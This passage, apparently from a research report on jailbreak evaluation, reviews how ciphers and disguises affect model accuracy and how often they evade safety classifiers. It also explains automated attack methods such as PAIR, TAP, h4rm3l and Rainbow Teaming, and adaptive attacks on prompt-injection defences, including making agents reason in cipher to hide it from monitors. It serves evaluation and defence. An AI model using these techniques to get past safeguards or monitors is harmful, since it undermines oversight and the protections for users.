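They then tried eight jailbreaks and scored only the questions that the model answered, so refusals didn't affect the result. The loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model normally solved 93.9% of the school problems. Under PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack described earlier, it lost 91% of that accuracy and solved only about 8%. Some of this loss may come from changes to the questions, although the researchers also tried a version of PAIR that was instructed not to change the question. By contrast, filling the prompt with examples of a compliant assistant reduced accuracy very little.

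How often a jailbreak got answers was a poor guide to their quality. PAIR and TAP got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but accuracy dropped by up to 26%.

Nikolić and colleagues also found that larger Llama models didn't lose less accuracy than smaller ones, and that harder mathematics didn't lead to larger losses. This is limited evidence about disguises, because only one of the eight jailbreaks was a disguise and none was a cipher. The disguise was a translation of the questions into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili, and with it the 70-billion-parameter model lost more than 40% of its accuracy on the hardest problems.

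### Reading a cipher and reasoning in it

Ciphers can further reduce a model's performance even when the model reads them well. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic) describes a 2025 study by Guo, Sleight and Roger, which found that models able to translate a cipher accurately still reasoned poorly when they had to write their reasoning in it. For example, a model might easily decode the ROT13 text "Jvyy vg enva gbzbeebj?" as "Will it rain tomorrow?" but make mistakes if it has to reason about air pressure and wind direction in ROT13.

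How much a cipher degrades the answer therefore depends on whether the model has to reason in it. The loss may be small if the model can decode the question, reason in English and encode only the final answer. But an attacker who also needs to hide the reasoning from a filter has to make the model reason in the cipher.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks, which split up a request and also disguised the answer, affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model scored 74.2% on the plain questions, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, relative losses of 34% and 56%. Guessing on four-option questions gives 25%, so the more damaging attack left the model only a little better than chance. But because the two attacks differed so much, the researchers worried that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy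 even less.

### The loss in stronger models

Zhu and colleagues tested whether these losses persist as models improve. They used 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers, ranging from leetspeak and Base64 to the elaborate bug bounty codes mentioned earlier. The other nine include role play and prompts that imitate a system's own instructions. Each jailbreak used the same template for every question.

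They put harmless questions inside these jailbreaks and sent them to five Claude models. The questions came from five multiple-choice benchmarks covering biology facts, laboratory protocols, DNA cloning, virology and general science. They tried ten ways of asking each question, such as telling the model to decode everything before answering, and kept the best result for each jailbreak and benchmark. They did the same for the plain questions. This imitates an attacker who works to get good answers.

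The table averages the paper's results over the five benchmarks. Opus 4.6 appears twice because the researchers also tested it at its maximum thinking effort, a setting that lets it reason at length before it answers.

| Model | Accuracy on plain questions | Average accuracy under jailbreaks | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
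| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

(The relative loss is the average of the losses on the separate benchmarks, so it differs slightly from what the two accuracy columns would give.)

The loss shrinks at every step. At maximum thinking, most of what remains comes from the cloning benchmark, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. The average relative loss on the other four benchmarks was about 3.5%. The cloning benchmark seems to have only 33 questions (97.0% is 32 out of 33), so its figures are less precise than the others.

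Jailbroken models also became much more capable in absolute terms. On every benchmark, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored higher under jailbreaks than Sonnet 4.5 did on plain questions. An attacker who accepts some loss of performance on the newest model can therefore do better than an honest user of a model from the previous year.

#### Why stronger models lose less

Much of the improvement comes from better decoding. In transcripts from three of the models, successful decoding was closely associated with correct answers, and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Leetspeak, Base64 and Morse code barely reduced the strongest models' performance, but a few codes remained difficult for every model.

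Longer disguises also tend to reduce accuracy more. The rank correlation between the number of tokens a jailbreak added to a question and the loss in accuracy was 0.69, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. On GPQA Diamond, the median jailbreak added 2,226 tokens and the longest more than 38,000. After accounting for length, unusual-looking text was no worse than predictable text.

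These findings add a condition to the capability window described earlier, because a model may read a disguised request well enough to answer it but not well enough to answer correctly. As models improve, more disguises produce answers that are both compliant and correct.

Zhu and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Nikolić and colleagues, who found no benefit from larger models. The different jailbreaks may explain this. A stronger model is better at reading a cipher, but it can't recover information that an attacker's rewrite has removed from the question. The difference in models may also matter, since the largest Llama 3.1 model is much weaker than Opus 4.6.

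#### What multiple-choice scores hide

A model that can't read a disguised question can still guess some answers correctly. In many of the tests, it could also see the answer options in plain text, because the researchers sent them in a second message. The published drops in accuracy therefore understate how much some jailbreaks reduce a model's ability.

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku 4.5 fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, a relative loss of 39%. Its accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing fell from 39.6 to 14.1 points, a loss of 64%. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the strongest model, subtracting the guessing rate raises the loss only from 5.5% to 7.6%.

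An attacker usually wants a long written answer, which may also have to be in cipher. Choosing among four options doesn't test this, so the real loss could be larger, even for a strong model. But accuracy in these tests is measured over all the questions, including any that a model refused because it recognised the form of a jailbreak, so some of the measured loss may come from refusals.

### Harder reasoning and longer tasks

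Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on tasks that require reasoning. To measure how much reasoning a benchmark needs, Zhu and colleagues compared the models' plain-text accuracy when they answered immediately with their accuracy under the best of the ten ways of asking. Reasoning added about 1 percentage point on the biology knowledge questions and 25 points on GPQA Diamond. Across all the models, the average relative loss of accuracy under jailbreaks was 12.0% on the knowledge questions and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

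One possible explanation is that decoding competes with reasoning and small errors build up over several steps. The researchers didn't test this. They compared only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and question length, and they call the pattern suggestive.

They also ran a preliminary test with an agent, a model that works through a long task by using tools and delegating parts of it to copies of itself. They used a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. At first the agent decoded its instructions once and did everything else in plain English, which a monitor could easily have read, so they prompted it to keep working in cipher.

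Nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, then caused an average relative loss of 40%. The loss was only 1.7% with ROT13 but 60.7% with Morse code. Depending on the code, the agent slipped into plain text in about a quarter to three quarters of its turns, so the test measures what happens when an agent partly follows the instruction to use a cipher. Still, the large losses fit Guo and colleagues' finding that models reason poorly in cipher. They also suggest that monitoring an agent's whole working process makes a disguise less useful to an attacker, who can no longer let the agent think in English.

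### The cost of getting past a classifier

A disguise that preserves a model's ability is no use to an attacker if a safeguard classifier blocks it. Zhu and colleagues sent 25 harmful biology prompts through each jailbreak to Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the three tested models that Anthropic protects with such classifiers. They measured how often the classifier failed to block the exchange.

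Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past the classifier, whether they reduced the model's accuracy a lot or a little. Some complex ciphers got through 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's capability by about a third. One attack that imitates official instructions got through 84% of the time on two of the models and reduced capability by 10% to 14%. An automated search attack also evaded the classifier, with little loss of capability.

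An exchange can get past the classifier without being a successful jailbreak, because the model might refuse or give a garbled answer that contains nothing to block. The researchers measured accuracy separately, on harmless questions, so the figures don't show how many of the 25 harmful prompts received correct answers. Each of those prompts also changes the rate by 4 percentage points.

The classifier appears to have caught nearly all uses of the simple encodings that strong models read almost perfectly, such as Base64. To get past it with a cipher, an attacker had to use a more complicated one and accept worse answers. The classifier therefore limited the damage even when it failed to block the attack.

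### Why defenders can't count on bad answers

In 2023 and 2024, poor answers limited the harm that a disguise could do. This limit weakens as models improve, even if a disguise still reduces accuracy by the same proportion. A cipher that reduces a model's accuracy by a third lowers a score of 90% to 60%, which is about what Haiku 4.5 scored on plain questions. For the simpler ciphers, the proportional loss has also fallen almost to zero.

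Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on the jailbreak tax in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Their evidence supports this for the Claude models they tested, but they tested no other model family. They also assume that losses on harmless biology questions carry over to harmful ones. A model might lose more on a dangerous request if its safety training makes it give vague or deliberately incomplete answers, which these tests wouldn't detect.

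The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes both the models and the classifiers. The results show that a jailbroken Claude remains highly capable, which doesn't make Anthropic's models look good but does strengthen the case for the kind of classifiers it has built. Independent tests on other companies' models would make the trend more certain. Until then, a developer who wants to argue that a disguise makes answers too poor to be dangerous would have to measure how much worse the answers get for that particular model, disguise and task.

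## What does it show when a model resists a list of known disguises?

When a model resists every disguise on a published list, those disguises no longer work on it in the form tested. The result is much weaker evidence about its safety training in general, because a published list is short, its items resemble one another, developers can train on it, and nobody revises the attacks that fail during the test.

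### Counting attempts and counting disguises

Suppose a tester applies six disguises to 7,826 harmful requests, and none of the 46,956 attempts succeeds. (The counts come from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, where a few attempts did succeed.) If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability p of success, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

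p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 46,956, the bound is about 0.006%, which looks like near-perfect safety.

But the attempts aren't independent. A model that has learned to refuse Base64 will probably refuse the last Base64 request for the same reason as the first. From no successes in 7,826 attempts with each disguise on the list, we can put the upper bound on its success rate at about 0.04%, but we learn almost nothing about disguises the tester left out.

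To learn about those, we have to count disguises instead of attempts. Imagine that the tester drew the six at random from all possible disguises, and let q be the share of all disguises that would work on this model often enough for the tester to notice. The same formula with n = 6 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39.

The result is therefore compatible with a model on which 39% of disguises work, and adding more requests wouldn't lower that figure. The tester would have to try 59 random disguises without a success to lower the bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%. Even if only 1% of disguises worked, an attacker using a program to draw them at random would have a 95% chance of finding a working one within 299 draws.

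Real results can be just as uneven. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 published attacks, some of them automated, on ten models with the same judge. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b resisted 15 of the attacks completely, and the average success rate against it was 9%. But Mousetrap, which scrambles a request and tells the model how to unscramble it, succeeded 82% of the time. Five attacks, including Mousetrap, succeeded at least 20% of the time. A tester who picked six of the 30 at random would have about a 30% chance of missing all five, and an 80% chance of missing Mousetrap.

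Six of the attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.1. A test using only those six would have given the model a perfect score, although another attack succeeded 94% of the time.

### Why the second bound is still too generous

The 39% bound assumes that the tested disguises were drawn at random, but developers have had more reason and opportunity to defend against known disguises than unpublished ones. Handa and colleagues think that newer models' safety training probably includes common ciphers such as Base64 and ROT13.

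A list of known disguises is also biased in the other direction, because researchers tend to publish disguises that worked, while a model couldn't read many of the disguises someone might invent at random. This bias matters less than it seems, because attackers can also skip disguises the model can't read.

The disguises on a list also tend to resemble one another. A filter that looks for unusually short tokens can stop Base64, binary and a Caesar cipher together, in which case those three disguises test only one defence. If the six disguises amount to only three independent draws, the bound rises from 39% to 63%.

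A list made up of one kind of attack can make a model look safer than it is. Fang and colleagues found that against GPT-5.1, attacks that obscured the request and had the model reconstruct it succeeded 26% of the time on average. Attacks that put the request in a formal structure, such as code or a specification, averaged 65%. On gpt-oss-120b, the formal structures averaged only 2%, so a list of code wrappers would have made that model look safe and missed the Mousetrap attack.

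Finally, a fixed list stops at the first refusal, when a determined attacker would try something else.

### Has the model seen the test?

A public list can end up in a model's training data, either through web scraping or because the developer added it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests in Base64 is a sensible fix for that encoding, but a Base64 test then no longer measures how well safety training generalises to unfamiliar forms. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns that developers can train against open prompts and optimise against open judges, which raises scores without making models more robust. MLCommons therefore publishes its methods and results but restricts access to material that would help an attacker.

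*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested safeguard classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones that the researchers wrote. Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts, with 91.0% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. The paper suggests that the classifier was overfitted to public benchmarks and may have seen them in training. However, the public prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones hid their purpose in a plausible context. Some of the drop presumably came from this added difficulty, and measuring how much would require new prompts that are openly harmful.

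*SoK* (2026) found less sign of contamination in chat models. Newer models resisted attacks better than older ones, by 40.2% on HarmBench and by 36.0% on a dataset they were very unlikely to have seen. Training two older models directly on HarmBench made them more robust, but they remained far behind the newest models. The paper concludes that most of the recent progress comes from better training rather than leaked benchmarks.

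That seems right for harmful requests in general. But HarmBench is mainly a collection of requests, and a model that generalises well to new requests could still generalise badly to new encodings.

### Testing with new attacks

One way around these problems is to keep producing new attacks. *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) treats each attack as a small program built from reusable text transformations. One transformation might shift letters by three places, turning "Good day" into "Jrrg gdb", and another might reverse the text. Applying both gives "bdg grrJ", which neither produces alone.

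In h4rm3l, a language model reads 15 existing attack programs and writes 20 new ones. The system tries each new program on five harmful requests, adds the programs that score above average to the pool of examples, and repeats. Over many rounds it produced 15,891 new attacks, of which 2,656 had an estimated success rate of at least 40%. These estimates are rough because each is based on only five requests.

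The researchers then took the ten best attacks for each of six models and stopped changing them. They ran these 60 attacks and 22 known ones on 50 requests.

| Model | Best known attack | Best new attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 94% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 82% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 44% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 58% | 90% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 28% | 74% |

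On Claude 3 Sonnet, none of the 22 known attacks worked on more than one request in 50, so the model would have scored almost perfectly on a test of known attacks. Anthropic had added extra filters to the researchers' account by then, which probably lowered the attacks' success rates on both Claude models.

The new attacks had an advantage because the system had optimised them against these same models. The table therefore shows that effective attacks existed outside the known list, but it doesn't show how common they were. The automated judge also made mistakes. Only 72% of the replies it classed as harmful were harmful according to human labels.

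The best attacks on one model were rarely as effective on another, and small changes to an attack could greatly affect its success. A set of attacks that Doumbouya and colleagues built for one model may therefore be a poor test of another. This also limits what we can infer from the 2026 study that supplied the worked example's numbers. The study took its six static attacks from h4rm3l but applied them one at a time, without searching for combinations, so its near-zero success rates are only for the individual attacks.

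*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that researchers can renew by rerunning a program. The program uses eight automated attacks to write prompts against four small open models, then keeps the prompts that work on the most models. Researchers send those prompts, unchanged, to models that were not used in the selection.

On ten such models, the strongest set succeeded 81.8% of the time, compared with 27.4% for role-play prompts that Shen and colleagues had collected in 2023. HarmBench's requests succeeded 18.4% of the time, but they had no jailbreak around them, so the role-play prompts are the fairer comparison. A fixed collection called WildJailbreaks succeeded 63.2% of the time, so a fixed list can still be a hard test if developers haven't yet defended their models against it.

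The hardest test isn't necessarily the best for comparing models. Zhang and colleagues measured separability, the share of model pairs whose success rates have non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The strongest set separated 71.1% of the pairs, while HarmBench separated 75.6%. A test that nearly every model fails can't distinguish them well, and neither can a list of old disguises that nearly every model passes.

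### How varied are the attacks?

Adding attacks to a list helps only if they test something new. Researchers commonly measure variety by the distance between prompts, the number of tactics or the range of harms covered, and each of these can mislead.

To measure distance, software converts each prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. For two embeddings u and v, the usual measure is

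cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A low average similarity suggests a varied set. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write attacks and rewarded it for variety. They found that it could easily raise its score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long prompts. Another method they tested produced attacks that scored as fairly diverse but looked much the same to a person.

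Prompts can also differ in subject while using the same tactic, such as a request for a satirical column about rain and another for one about snow. Beutel and colleagues therefore removed the part of each embedding that reflected the attack's goal and measured the diversity of what remained, which they call style. Two versions of their method had almost the same overall diversity, at 0.15 and 0.14, but the second had higher style diversity, at 0.48 compared with 0.38.

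Ciphers cause a similar problem. The Caesar and Atbash versions of "Good day" look different, but both ciphers substitute letters, so a single defence might stop both.

Counting tactics avoids this, but the count depends on how finely someone divides them. The 25 Caesar shifts could count as 25 tactics or one. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) instead groups attacks by the defence they are meant to get past. It distinguishes input checks from output checks, and checks on literal wording from checks on intent.

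Researchers tested 13 techniques on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Techniques aimed at literal input checks scored 13%, while those aimed at the output stage scored 72% to 79%. Misspellings and encodings mostly target literal checks, so a tester could add dozens of them and still be testing mainly the strongest defence. The scores include partial credit for replies that leak some harmful information, which raised the overall figure from 22.6% to 52.7%. The researchers couldn't see which check had blocked a prompt, so they had to infer the defences from the models' replies.

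Coverage of harm types is easy to count, and it's useful because models have different weak spots. Handa and colleagues found that adult content was among the categories where ciphers worked best on GPT-4o and among those where they worked worst on Gemini 1.5 Flash. But covering more harms doesn't add disguises. The 7,826 requests in the worked example cover 55 kinds of harm but use only six disguises.

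A benchmark can also include a request but no attack that works on it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the old role-play prompts covered 97.5% of the chosen requests, but on an average model at least one prompt worked for only 42.1% of them.

### Three ways to pass

Even with a varied list, a model may resist a disguise for any of three reasons. It may recognise the format and refuse whatever the message contains, it may be unable to decode the message, or it may understand the request and refuse it. Only the third gives us much reason to expect the model to refuse the same request in another form it can read. Three controls help distinguish these reasons.

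| Why the model passed | Harmless request in the same disguise | Harmless text to decode | Harmful request in a new cipher the model can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recognises the format | It refuses | It may decode the text or refuse | It may answer |
| It can't decode the message | It gives a garbled or irrelevant reply | It fails | It may answer |
| It understands the request and refuses | It answers | It succeeds | It refuses |

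The harmless requests should resemble the harmful ones as closely as possible. Handa and colleagues rewrote 50 harmful requests so that they kept the alarming words but asked for something safe. For the imaginary model that refuses to discuss the weather, a tester might ask how to spell "forecast". Testers still need to read the replies carefully. The small model gpt-oss-20b seemed to mishandle 40% of the harmless requests in one cipher, but the automated judge had misread some replies that mentioned avoiding harmful instructions.

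To test decoding, the same researchers built CipherBench from 240 harmless sentences and ten ciphers. When they replaced the sentences' letters with random characters, the models' decoding success fell by 79% on average. The models were evidently guessing much of the text from familiar words and grammar instead of applying the cipher's rule. They also decoded short sentences more easily than long ones. A decoding test should therefore use ordinary sentences about as long as the harmful requests.

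A model may not need to decode every word of a request to answer it. When harmful requests were written in a cipher that shifts each letter one key to the right on a keyboard, GPT-4o fully decoded only 6% of them but gave harmful answers to 16%. The researchers noticed that models could often work out a request's meaning from the parts they had decoded.

Their results for two of the ciphers show how misleading a pass can be without these controls. Word substitution is the invented cipher described earlier, which comes with a glossary.

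| Model | Cipher | Harmful requests decoded | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ROT13 | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Word substitution | 58% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | ROT13 | 0% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Word substitution | 92% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | ROT13 | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Word substitution | 90% | 88% |

All three models look safe when tested only on ROT13. Gemini and Llama resisted it because they couldn't read it, and both usually gave harmful answers when given a cipher they could read. GPT-5 could read both ciphers, and it wasn't just rejecting the format, since it correctly answered harmless requests in cipher.

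GPT-5's decoding figures may be too low, because a model that refuses immediately doesn't show whether it understood the request. Testing it on harmless text would give a better estimate, but Handa and colleagues left GPT-5 out of CipherBench to save money.

When a model can't decode a disguise at all, the simplest option is to leave that result out of its safety score. For Gemini and Llama, that would mean discarding the ROT13 results.

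An invented cipher stops being new once someone publishes it or a developer trains a model on it. Testers can avoid this by having a program generate a different cipher each time, as Huang and colleagues did with their random codes.

### What a fixed list is good for

A fixed list is still useful because a tester can send the same prompts to two versions of a model without needing a skilled attacker or a second model to write new ones. Programmers use regression tests in a similar way, rerunning them after every change to check that old faults haven't returned.

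Suppose a developer saves 1,000 disguised weather questions. The old version of its model answers two of them and the new version answers 40. Since the prompts haven't changed, the developer knows to look for a change in the model or its safeguards. Updates can make a model less safe, as the higher success rate of persuasion on Claude Fable 5.1 suggests. A saved list can reveal this before release.

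A model's resistance to a list of known attacks is meaningful only if the attacks were copied accurately. Fang and colleagues had AI agents rebuild published attacks as working software. For five of the attacks, copies based on the paper alone succeeded 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 86.3% when the agents could also consult the original code. A small error in a copied prompt could therefore look like an improvement in the model. Testers can check for this by running each attack on an older model known to be vulnerable to it.

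Rebuilding an attack took the agents 28 minutes on average, so keeping a list up to date needn't take long. Fang and colleagues propose numbered releases of their benchmark, with regression tests that keep old results comparable as new attacks are added. A developer could use the public attacks to track changes over time and keep others secret to test generalisation. The secret attacks would also become less useful over time, because a developer who keeps adjusting a model to improve its score on them is indirectly training on them.

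When a model fails on the list, the result is more informative than a pass, because one disguise confirmed to work is enough to show that the weakness remains. If the list is public, the problem is also urgent, because anyone can copy the disguise without special skill.

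## Do automated attacks and human experts make a harder test?

Automated attacks and human experts usually make a harder test, because a program or a person can rewrite a prompt after a refusal and try again. However, an automated attacker can also settle on one trick and repeat it thousands of times, which reveals little more than a short list of hand-made prompts would.

### Revising the prompt after each refusal

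PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, uses one language model to attack another. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. The attacking model receives a goal and writes a prompt.
2. The target model answers it.
3. A judge decides whether the answer is a successful jailbreak.
4. If it isn't, the attacking model reviews the prompt, the answer and the verdict, then writes an improved prompt.

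The attacking model sees every failed attempt, while the target receives each prompt as a new conversation. If the imaginary weather model refuses "Will it rain tomorrow?", the attacker might ask on behalf of a farmer planning a harvest. If the target replies that it never predicts the weather, the attacker might ask what a falling barometer usually means.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these loops in parallel for each request, with at most three rounds in each, so a request could receive up to 90 prompts. On 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded 48% of the time with GPT-4 and 73% with Gemini Pro. Ten leading hand-written templates from JailbreakChat averaged 3% with GPT-4 and 17% with Gemini Pro. PAIR had many more tries than any one template, but that can't explain the whole gap on GPT-4. Even if each template had worked on different requests, the ten together would have covered only about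 30%. PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests with Llama 2 and none with Claude 2.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) is an extension of PAIR that follows several lines of attack at once. As Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Tree of Attacks*, the attacking model writes four new versions of each prompt. A second model discards any version that has drifted away from the original request. The program sends the rest to the target, scores the answers from 1 to 10, and keeps the ten best prompts for the next round. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search, a standard technique that keeps a fixed number of candidates at each step. Over ten rounds, TAP can send at most

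4 + 16 + (8 × 40) = 340 prompts.

Without the limit of ten, the last round alone could need 4¹⁰, or about a million.

TAP succeeded on 90% of 50 requests to GPT-4 and PAIR on 60%, although TAP sent fewer prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues then removed parts of TAP and tested it on GPT-4 Turbo to see what each part contributed.

| Version | Success rate | Average prompts per request |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
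| Keeps prompts that drift off topic | 72% | 55.4 |
| Writes one new version instead of four | 48% | 33.1 |

The researchers restarted the last version up to 40 times per request, so too few tries doesn't explain its lower success rate. Discarding stray prompts saved effort and probably raised the success rate, because stray prompts could otherwise fill all ten places.

Reusing TAP's saved prompts worked much less well than running its search again. Of 45 prompts that had worked on GPT-4, only five worked on Claude 3 Opus. When Mehrotra and colleagues ran a new search against Claude 3 Opus, it succeeded on 60% of the requests.

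The search procedure can become outdated too. In the tests by Fang and colleagues described earlier, TAP never succeeded on GPT-5.1. They ran each attack with the settings from its original paper, so TAP might have done better with a newer attacking model. Across ten models, attacks that revised their prompts in response to the target's replies had the highest average success rate, at 60%. But on GPT-5.1 they averaged 27%, compared with 51% for attacks that generated many candidates and kept the best. Fang and colleagues suggest that feedback helps less when refusals are uninformative.

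Longer searches are also more likely to end in a false success, because the program stops at the first answer the judge accepts. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, a search with 60 failed attempts has about a 45% chance of ending this way. This may be one reason the panel in Franco's 2026 study rejected so many of the successes first credited to repeated refinement. Judges can also miss real jailbreaks. In a check on 100 replies, the judge that Chao and colleagues used missed 47% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly accepted 7% of the failures.

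### Mode collapse

An automated attacker can succeed nearly every time and still expose only one weakness. This often happens when researchers train the attacker by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If the attacker uses trick i with probability pᵢ, and the trick works with probability sᵢ, its average reward is

p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

The attacker maximises this sum by always using its best trick. Suppose three tricks work on the weather model 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. An attacker that splits its attempts equally among them succeeds 60% of the time, while one that uses only the first succeeds 90% of the time. Training therefore pushes the attacker to drop the other two, a narrowing called mode collapse, although the developer needs to know about all three.

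Beutel and colleagues compared several attackers against GPT-4 Turbo. On their diversity measure, a score near zero means that the attacks are almost identical.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Given one example, with no further training | 1% | 0.24 |
| Trained mainly to succeed | 96% | 0.02 |
| Also penalised for resembling its earlier attacks | 69% | 0.08 |
| Full method, with a reward for varied style | 79% | 0.14 |

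In their full method, a language model first turns a large collection of requests into separate goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal. It earns a reward for keeping its first attempt close to an example, which differs from goal to goal, and for making later attempts unlike the earlier ones. The researchers multiply the parts of the reward:

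reward = success × closeness to the example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity.

Any part of the reward that doesn't apply to an attempt stays constant. An attempt's difference is 1 minus its similarity to the closest earlier attempt. If the attacker repeats a trick that works 90% of the time, with a difference of only 0.1, it earns 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, ignoring the other parts of the reward. A new trick that works 30% of the time, with a difference of 0.8, earns 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the attacker does better by switching.

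The 79% success rate comes from a general moderation classifier, which checks whether an answer breaks any of its rules. On the tests written for the individual goals, the attackers trained over several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time. They had mostly learned to provoke some prohibited answer rather than the one they were supposed to get. Results also varied considerably between training runs.

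*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) prevents collapse by reserving space for different attacks in a grid, with ten kinds of harm along one side and ten styles of attack, such as role play and misspellings, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. The program repeatedly takes a prompt from one cell and has a language model rewrite it for another. It sends the new prompt to the target, and a judge compares the answer with the one produced by the second cell's current prompt. The program keeps whichever prompt produced the more harmful answer.

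This is known as quality-diversity search. A role-play prompt can only displace another role-play prompt about the same kind of harm, so one good trick can't fill the whole grid. The program also works on weak cells more often and rejects rewrites that barely change the original. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked on small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% worked on Mistral and Vicuna. The attack did worse when Samvelyan and colleagues improved each cell separately instead of moving ideas between cells.

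People choose the grid's rows and columns in advance, so if nobody lists invented ciphers as a style, a grid full of successful prompts may contain none. Beutel and colleagues' method needs less planning, but it depends on a numerical measure of variety, and researchers haven't agreed on a good one.

### Attacking a particular defence

A developer can test a defence by having someone design an attack specifically against it. Nasr and colleagues did this for 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero as reported in their original papers. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

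The researchers chose a method to suit each defence, usually reinforcement learning or an evolutionary search. In the evolutionary search, a language model rewrites earlier attempts after seeing how they scored and what the target did. A grid similar to the one in *Rainbow Teaming* keeps the surviving attempts varied.

Ten of the 12 defences are against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for somebody else, such as a calendar entry or a web page. The table shows some of the results on the AgentDojo benchmark, where the model works as an office assistant. The static attack is one fixed template, while the search could make up to 800 attempts per case.

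| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (input filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (input filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the model twice and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

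The static template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A researcher who tested only that template would have measured a 0% attack success rate against any defence, even a useless one. The search shows that the model was vulnerable throughout and that some defences helped a little.

A filter that recognises a disguise may not stop an adaptive attacker, who can drop the disguise and try something else. In the filter study by Xin and colleagues, PromptGuard flagged every prompt scrambled by CodeChameleon. Here it hardly slowed the search, although the two tests involve different tasks and possibly different versions of the filter. The search did try Base64, leetspeak and other encodings, but most of the successful examples in the paper are in plain English and look like routine office instructions.

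Only two of the 12 defences are against jailbreaks. RPO adds a protective prompt that a program has optimised against known attacks, and Circuit Breakers changes the model through training. Adaptive attacks beat RPO 98% of the time and Circuit Breakers 100% of the time. Two defences are much less evidence than the headline figure suggests, and both are research defences rather than complete commercial systems. In some of the attacks on filters, the search also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which real attackers usually can't see.

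Attacks can also succeed more often when they draw on details of how a defence works. The defence MELON runs the model a second time on a harmless task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. In one test, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about the second run. The rate rose to 95% when the researchers gave the attacking program a full description of the defence.

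Automated attackers can exploit the scoring system as well as the defence. One attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to continue repetition. This trick did not test the defence, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

#### How people compared with the search

People in Nasr and colleagues' competition faced 29 of the same scenarios as the automated search. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

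This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario, while the search had a single run. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

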